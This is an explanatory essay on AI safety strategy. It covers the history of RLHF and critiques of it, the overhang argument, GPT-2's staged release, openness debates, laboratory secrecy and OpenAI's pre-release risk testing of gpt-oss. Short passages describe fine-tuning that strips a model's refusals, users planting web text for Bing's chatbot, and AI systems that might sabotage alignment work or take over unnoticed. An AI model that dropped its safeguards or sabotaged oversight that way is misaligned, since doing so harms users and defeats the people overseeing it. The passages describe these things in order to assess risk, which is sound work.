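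The other two laboratories followed similar paths. At DeepMind, Irving and Jack Rae started the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had doubted that the method would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. For its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the researchers wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and had to build one because no suitable assistant existed. Anthropic then published a paper on training the assistant with RLHF, and later introduced Constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives much of the feedback that people had given before.

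### Ngo's argument

According to Ngo, people who called themselves alignment researchers at each of the three companies first helped make language models bigger and then used RLHF to make them pleasant to use. He finds little in OpenAI's RLHF papers that someone trying only to maximise capabilities would have done differently. The harder work that was supposed to justify the RLHF work mostly didn't follow. He knows of two attempts at OpenAI to study oversight in a more principled way, and says neither got very far.

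In Ngo's view, the term "alignment research" lost its meaning through a chain of justifications. Early theorists worked directly on how to align a very capable system. Christiano then worked on RLHF because it would help such research later. Amodei pushed for larger models partly because they would help work like Christiano's. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Each step sounds reasonable, but a few more like these could justify almost any work on AI.

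Almost nobody objected in public. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed Amodei's strategy of scaling up, but he can find no public criticism that Christiano made while at OpenAI. Christiano's good reputation therefore helped make the company's whole strategy look respectable. Ngo also criticises himself for once strongly downvoting a LessWrong post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, which he probably did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

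The record supports the pattern reasonably well, since the papers exist and the same few people appear repeatedly. It supports Ngo's account of motives much less, because that depends on private conversations and his interpretation of what other people were thinking. He has also withdrawn his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. Commenters had replied that OpenAI kept the paper private for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

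Ngo also said he had moved a little towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that turned out badly, after a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually hard to please, had praised an early OpenAI paper on the method. Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had predicted that too much optimisation would break RLHF, and had then measured how much was too much.

Sam Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models at Anthropic, partly agrees with the essay. He says he would have made most of Christiano's choices, so if those choices made things worse, he should change his own. But he isn't convinced they did. He argues that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so nearly any progress on alignment will help companies sell those products, and higher sales are weak evidence about whether the work was worth doing. He also defends developing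 RLHF before debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the arguing helped or whether the improvement came entirely from ordinary human feedback.

Marks thinks things could easily have gone worse. Today's systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and most reason in text that people can read. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck. Neither can show how much safety research contributed.

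The line between alignment and capabilities may be blurred but still exist. One commenter cited *Safetywashing*, a paper that compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on about half of the benchmarks, including those for alignment with human preferences, correlated closely with general ability. Progress on that half will probably come anyway as models improve, so it makes sense for safety researchers to report this correlation and concentrate on the other half.

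### Would RLHF have arrived anyway?

In his 2023 retrospective, Christiano argues that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, and that companies would have adopted it once it became important. In a footnote he added much later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought the arrival of powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

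He replied to critics that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because it was free and easy to talk to, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become.

Ngo responds that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, but he wrongly describes the model it was compared with as one that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. That model was plain GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence about Christiano's claim. Contractors also preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the model trained on demonstrations 73% of the time, which bears directly on the claim. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference, but contractors still preferred the supervised model's answer about a quarter of the time.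 A ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have been a worse product, but recognisably the same kind.

Average quality may be the wrong measure, though, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and unhinged replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company could sell a chatbot trained with RLHF but not one that had only supervised training. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not. It also searched the web, so users could plant text for it to find. The Bing case is weak evidence, but it makes Christiano's "very similar" look too strong.

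Even if RLHF mattered, someone else might have developed it soon afterwards. Christiano thinks Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that safety concerns motivated Schulman too. He also said that no capabilities-focused laboratory had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its people came from OpenAI. Sparrow is also weak evidence of independent development, because Irving led it.

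Other groups were training models to follow instructions using large collections of language tasks with written instructions, such as FLAN and T0. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these two collections, contractors preferred the results to OpenAI's demonstration-trained model only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. So without safety researchers the field would probably still have produced a usable chatbot, but it would have started from a worse method, and the delay could well have been months. Christiano's estimate of a few days seems too low if it is meant to include that delay.

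Habryka and Christiano also estimated the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka thought it had added about $10 billion to AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023, and had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that the release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Both made these guesses within months of the launch. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some of that money would have come after GPT-4 even without ChatGPT, but the lower estimates now look too low.

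Christiano himself thinks the stronger criticism of safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all. DeepMind offers a rough comparison. It had plenty of money and talent, but until 2020 its leaders paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models and favoured agents that learned in virtual worlds. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". That suggests safety researchers sped up the turn to language models at DeepMind as well as at OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-3 appeared in the same year and would have got DeepMind's attention even without Irving.

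### The overhang argument

Christiano also defends RLHF on grounds that would hold even if it did speed up AI progress. If nobody worked on making language models useful, chips would keep improving and unused potential, which people in this debate call an overhang, would build up. When someone finally found the missing method, AI would become much more capable almost at once, and society would have less time to react. Using up the overhang early would make dangerous systems arrive sooner but more gradually.

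In a made-up example, growth in computing power adds one unit of capability a year, starting from zero, and RLHF adds three units whenever someone invents it. Systems become close to dangerous at 8 units and dangerous at 10. In the last row, the early success of RLHF attracts investors, and growth rises to 1.5 units a year.

| | Close to dangerous | Dangerous | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF in year 8** | Year 8 | Year 8 | None |
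| **RLHF in year 2** | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| **RLHF in year 2, with more investment** | Year 4 | Early in year 6 | 16 months |

In the second row, inventing RLHF early gives up three years of safety research on weak systems and gains two years of research on systems close to the dangerous kind. The trade is good if a late year is worth more than one and a half early ones. Christiano thinks most effective safety work will happen late, when researchers can study deceptive behaviour in real systems, so he should happily accept it. With more investment, the trade gives up four early years for 16 late months, so a late year must be worth more than three early ones.

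The argument is coherent, but it gets weaker as AI progress attracts more money, and ChatGPT attracted a great deal. Ngo says people used the argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI progress they wanted, always assuming that some other part would hold things back. According to him, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang again.

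Ngo also thinks the argument fits badly with a view now common among safety researchers, that AI systems may soon improve themselves very quickly through better software alone. If they're right, a shortage of chips might not slow progress as much as the argument assumed. One commenter answered that this self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips, so having it happen early could help. Another thought it would likely happen just as spending on chips was growing fastest, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Even Marks, who accepts most of Christiano's other arguments, says the ones about overhang look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

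### Should safety researchers work at the laboratories?

Many young safety researchers must decide whether to work at AGI labs, and the history of RLHF bears on that choice. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, advised them against it. He argued that their work helps companies sell more general systems, that managers can move them to other projects, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people and lobby politicians. He also complained that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, was listing jobs at these companies, including some that had little to do with safety.

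80,000 Hours replied that technical safety research at the laboratories was not harmful on balance, and that for some of its readers even a non-safety job there could be the best next step. A commenter gave the usual argument for this, that if you turn down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. Colleagues also tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a few persuasive people who take the danger seriously can change the prevailing view at a company.

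The argument that it makes little difference who takes a job is strongest when one person is deciding alone. If hundreds of people refuse together, the company may have to hire noticeably weaker staff or pay more. Ellen similarly said that organisations such as 80,000 Hours could change the choices of a whole community. RLHF is also a bad example for the argument, because its developers seem to have been unusually hard to replace.

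Working inside AI laboratories did build expertise. Christiano argues that researchers who avoid anything useful to a company will never learn how to make a complicated safety method work in practice, and Marks makes a similar argument about experience with real products. But Marks thinks joining a laboratory to gain political leverage over it is now a weak plan, since employees will matter less as AI does more of the research. He says that Anthropic's leaders have generally responded to good arguments from safety staff, and that better evidence would therefore help more than extra pressure. He also finds it plausible that some researchers on the laboratories' safety teams should leave for independent research groups or government evaluators, but thinks it depends on the case.

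Staying out of capabilities work can also hurt safety researchers, as Jan Kulveit described in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, members of his small Prague alignment group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate thoughts. They decided not to publish and went back to theory. Nobody gave them credit for this, and for a time the group struggled to keep people and raise money. Kulveit thinks the group might have become larger and better known if it had pursued the ideas.

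He made the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many safety advocates admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public. If Kokotajlo had been even more far-sighted, he might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have listened to him. Ngo admits that his own readers listen to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He hopes for smaller communities that do reward restraint. One reader suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of each withheld idea, then revealing the idea once somebody else had found it. A fingerprint would prove that you had the idea, but to show that the idea was good you would have to develop it, which you had decided not to do.

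### Automating alignment research

An argument like the one over RLHF is now taking place about whether AI systems should do alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year. He objects that a model good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research. He says that if the effort had started a few years earlier, it might well have led to the invention of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

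Marks describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must not seize power and must help people make the next generation safe without sabotaging the work. Even small improvements are then valuable, because they carry forward. Much of the help would involve tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately, so Marks thinks research on overseeing such tasks is important. Ngo expects the same research to remove one of the next big obstacles to greater capability, as RLHF removed an earlier one.

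Ngo's deeper worry is that the plan may be failing without anyone noticing. Nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to taking over, so each generation could appear safe until one took over. He suggests tracking whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain from using them, although that would also be hard to measure.

How much the extra capability matters depends on who will do the remaining alignment research. One commenter argued that if AI systems eventually do 90% of it, speeding them up could be worthwhile even if that advances capabilities more than alignment. But this argument holds only if people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. RLHF has the same weakness, which Christiano had hoped debate and iterated amplification would fix.

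## GPT-2 and the withholding of research results

Hardly anyone knew that Kulveit's group in Prague was holding back its ideas, but OpenAI had already tried withholding its work publicly. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, and said in the same post that it would not release the full model. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The decision was unusual in a field where researchers published nearly everything.

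### The staged release

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose seven authors included Dario Amodei, listed the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data.

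OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that it knew other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many people could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", which it did not propose to do.

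In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while watching for harm.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper |
| **May** | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| **August** | 774 million | 50% | Model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
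| **November** | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Four universities and institutes studied the models under special agreements. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. In a later test without this selection, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. The 774-million-parameter version was already public, and OpenAI cited the small increase in credibility between it and the full model as a reason to release the full model.

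Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but that isn't enough when machine-written text is rare. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written, and a detector classifies both human and machine text correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

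In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. OpenAI found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and blamed this on press coverage of its own announcement. The talk had declined by mid-May. Forums reveal little about governments or skilled criminals, as the report acknowledges, and several governments had experimented with the model.

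We can't tell from this finding whether the delay prevented harm, because few people had a full-size model to misuse. But the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing and had been public for more than two months. That is some evidence that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger from low-skilled users.

### Copies, imitators and critics

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. For the last couple of months that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download a similar one. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete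 example of a staged release.

Some groups followed OpenAI's cautious approach. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of Grover, a GPT-2-like model that wrote fake news. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large model of its own, and the start-up AI21 released only a version comparable in size to models that were already public. This is fairly good evidence of influence on company practice, since OpenAI acted first and at least two of the groups explicitly adopted a similar approach, although the groups gave up little and did so only temporarily.

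Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who worked on language as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get attention. Packt Hub collected some of the reactions on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, another professor, thought the work was good but called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because the company could make the model seem more impressive, prevent replication and talk about saving the world.

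OpenAI answered that other fields with obvious potential for misuse, such as biotechnology and computer security, had long debated what to publish, and that AI would have to do the same. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Partner agreements partly addressed the complaint about replication, but each took a long time to negotiate, and researchers without a partnership or a large computing budget still had to wait.

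Researchers also disagreed about whether releasing large models would help defenders. Grover's developers argued that it would, because a model good at writing fake news is also the best at detecting it. But OpenAI found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, beat one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent size. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than the model itself, and OpenAI had been publishing samples since May.

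The critics were right that GPT-2 contained no great new idea, and that publicity about its dangers also served as advertising. But they look wrong about GPT-2's importance. OpenAI had found that a simple method kept producing better results as the models got bigger, and the same method led to GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Safety advocates disagreed about openness before GPT-2. OpenAI's founding in late 2015 started the argument, and Krakovna (2016) described a split both inside and outside the safety community in *Clopen AI*. Many people feared that secrecy would leave a few developers in control of an enormously powerful technology. Bostrom covered the subject most thoroughly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

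Bostrom favoured almost all openness in the short run. Ideas and software cost little to copy, so sharing them spreads their benefits quickly. He was less sure about the long run, because a company that can't profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. He still guessed that progress would speed up if a laboratory chose on its own to publish more basic research.

He worried about the end of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's only advantage is whatever extra computing power and data it has. Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take those months and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but not if its lead is two months. A leader with a small lead could also lose it by choosing a safe version that is much slower or weaker than the unsafe one.

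Openness also increases the number of rival developers near the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one will refuse to wait. Suppose each rival independently has a probability *r* of going ahead without safeguards. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 10%, the chance is 27% with three rivals and 88% with 20.

Bostrom weighed this against the value of outside scrutiny, which may improve safety work more than it improves capabilities. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their system is safe than about whether it works, because tests of capability give clearer feedback. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing this was one of OpenAI's stated aims. If rivals expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they also have less reason to cut corners on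 safety.

He concluded that the answer depends on what a developer discloses. Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Openness about code and algorithms was the most worrying, though perhaps not yet, because anything published in 2017 would have spread widely by the final stage anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, but rivals would find little reassurance in a promise to share that it could withdraw.

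GPT-2 fits parts of this analysis. Within months, its release led to useful tools, including a code autocompleter and a grammar-correction system. Outside scrutiny also worked, much of it from partners with private access to the larger versions, so some of the benefit of openness didn't require publishing the weights.

The weights were the wrong thing for OpenAI to withhold if it wanted to slow the race between laboratories. Withholding them makes misuse harder for people who can't train a model, which was the stated aim. It does much less to preserve a lead over people who can, and they could read the method in the paper. Any competent laboratory could also see from the announcement that scaling up was worth trying. By August the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's.

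OpenAI faced the same problem when it eventually published the scaling-laws paper. *What just happened?* argues that publication did a lot to convince academics that general AI was plausible. This may have made some of them more worried, but the paper also showed competitors where to invest.

None of this tests Bostrom's main fear. In 2019 no laboratory needed a lead in order to pause and make a dangerous system safe.

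### New rules for publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had adopted a much stricter rule in November 2018, three months before GPT-2. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay private unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The institute feared that insights into alignment might also help people build more capable systems, and it wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later it reported that the research had largely failed to meet its hopes. Outsiders had little way to learn from the failure or to judge whether any of the unpublished results were dangerous.

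The NeurIPS conference tried a milder measure in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements in 2021 and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and how far they dealt with harms. Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from the whole conference, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the requirement with a checklist. The statements may have made some researchers think, but an author could describe a danger and still publish the method, so there was little reason to expect research to change.

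Structured access had more effect on what companies did. It lets people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, without getting the model's weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, limit what the model does and cut off users. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane set out this arrangement in a 2022 paper. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way from 2020 and released no further language-model weights until 2025. The arrangement also let OpenAI charge for each use, so it would probably have spread without any safety argument.

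The protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

Structured access also lets the developer choose its own critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed choosing among several tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. Both proposals would take some of the choice away from the company, which is the part companies have least reason to adopt voluntarily.

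### Why laboratories stopped publishing their methods

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI did publish less, but competition seems to have been the larger reason. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

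In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, intended to stop competitors benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

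The research a company withholds is better evidence of its motive than its statements are. A laboratory worried mainly about safety would hide methods that make dangerous systems easier to build, and would be fairly willing to publish its models' weaknesses. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind reportedly held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Hiding Google's poor results protects sales. The commercial reason for hiding the OpenAI work is less clear, but perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel. Neither decision looks like an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

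Commercial secrecy could still have the effect Bostrom wanted, because hiding a method preserves a lead whatever the motive. But a lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. A company that keeps secrets to beat its competitors has no obvious reason to do that, and it can publish a risky method whenever publishing becomes profitable.

Bostrom expected one pressure toward openness, because talented researchers like to publish and companies want to hire them. DeepMind's recent loss of staff may be an example. Its share of hires among researchers and advanced engineers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later, according to a Zeki Data analysis reported by Nolan. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. This is weak evidence, since staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and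 the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep their most valuable methods secret, so many were evidently willing to work for secretive employers even if they missed publishing.

### What secrecy costs safety advocates

To change a research project, an advocate has to know that it exists. When laboratories published their methods, an outsider could read a paper, see where the work was heading and object. Now outsiders may never see some of the most important systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Withholding a model protects the public from some misuse, but the company can still use it, and outsiders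 can't check how dangerous it is.

Disclosure about risk is hard to separate from disclosure about methods. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had just promised the evaluators independence. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to know to judge a model's risk. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers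 can say when it has made large cuts.

Secrecy also makes restraint difficult to reward. Outsiders can't tell a laboratory that secretly drops a dangerous line of research from one that never thought of it or one that is still pursuing it, so donors, recruits and rivals can't respond to the decision. In the two-company example, a company that goes slow in secret doesn't raise *q*, its rival's confidence that it is going slow.

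GPT-2 showed that announcing restraint has its own problems. OpenAI had to describe what it was withholding, which advertised the result to competitors, and many researchers assumed that it only wanted attention. OpenAI also didn't know, when it made the announcement, whether others were about to release something similar, and even afterwards it could rarely find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to each other privately before publishing. This would let them coordinate without alerting everyone else, but the public would have to trust their account of what they had agreed to hold back.

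## OpenAI's 2025 release of open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had released GPT-2 in stages, but this time it tried to find out before release how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the finished model.

### What a download allows

Under structured access, the developer keeps control of the model and can withdraw it. The developer loses that control once people have the weights on their own machines.

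*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what users gain from open weights and what the developer loses. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety and governance group, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Researchers can study a model's parameters directly, which some research on how models think requires. An organisation can run the model without sending sensitive data outside. People who speak a language that AI companies neglect can fine-tune the model (train it further) to handle that language.

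Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and one person who does this can share the modified model with everyone. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. The developer can't see these changes. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

### Two delays and two models

OpenAI first planned to release an open model in June 2025. Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests. Gizmodo quoted his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

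The tests took less than a month, and OpenAI published the models on 5 August. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as roughly equal in reasoning to o4-mini, one of the company's recent closed models. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The licence lets anyone modify the models and sell products built on them.

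OpenAI said it wanted to help smaller organisations and poorer countries, and to spread AI made in the United States. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) noted that the release also let the company leave the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

### Attacking the model before release

Developers had usually judged the dangers of an open model by how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the model as released, which a determined attacker will change. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good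 one from scratch.

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. OpenAI then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and another to be good at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The threshold came from OpenAI's policy on severe risks, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that its closed model o3 was below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the researchers used o3 for comparison.

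The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3. The hacking results were reassuring at the time. The hacking version scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and stopping too early, which extra training in hacking did little to fix.

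Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and their software tools were simple. A real attacker could also restore the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill using procedures that aren't available online. It also updated an old virology test, described the imagined attacker's resources more clearly, and separated cases where a model refused from cases where it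 failed.

OpenAI rejected some requests. One reviewer wanted every test to use a stronger set-up, in which the model makes several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.

METR made 17 of the recommendations, but its review was narrow. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and that METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but said that its conclusions hadn't changed.

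METR's most important unmet request was for a clear public definition of High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss fell short on ProtocolQA too, but they couldn't tell what score would have stopped the release.

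The reviewers almost certainly improved the tests, because many of OpenAI's changes closely match their specific requests. But the changes took only a few weeks of work, and there is no sign that any of them affected the decision to release.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked how much danger gpt-oss would add to that from models people could already download, which is called marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The steps are to specify a threat, work out the existing risk and defences, estimate how much risk the new model adds, consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions made. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people get around the safeguards on those too.

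The reasoning is sensible, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. OpenAI found that, on most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It hadn't retrained the competing models to be dangerous, so it probably underestimated their danger and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available for testing. But two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study, and OpenAI concluded that they had caught up with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same model a little earlier, it would have found a larger marginal risk by the same method.

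Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose that open models create a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and that every developer agrees to release a model only if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. After 24 such releases, the risk could reach 0.1% × 1.1²⁴, or about 1% a year, although nobody has broken the rule. A fixed limit of 0.2% a year would have stopped the eighth release.

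The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring any additions to it. Better defences could then keep the total below that level even as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy for a developer to justify each open release by comparing it with the last. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone. It also argues that if companies normally decide this way, they have little reason to agree on a common limit. The same problem arises with the three laboratories that each say someone else would have built the dangerous system anyway.

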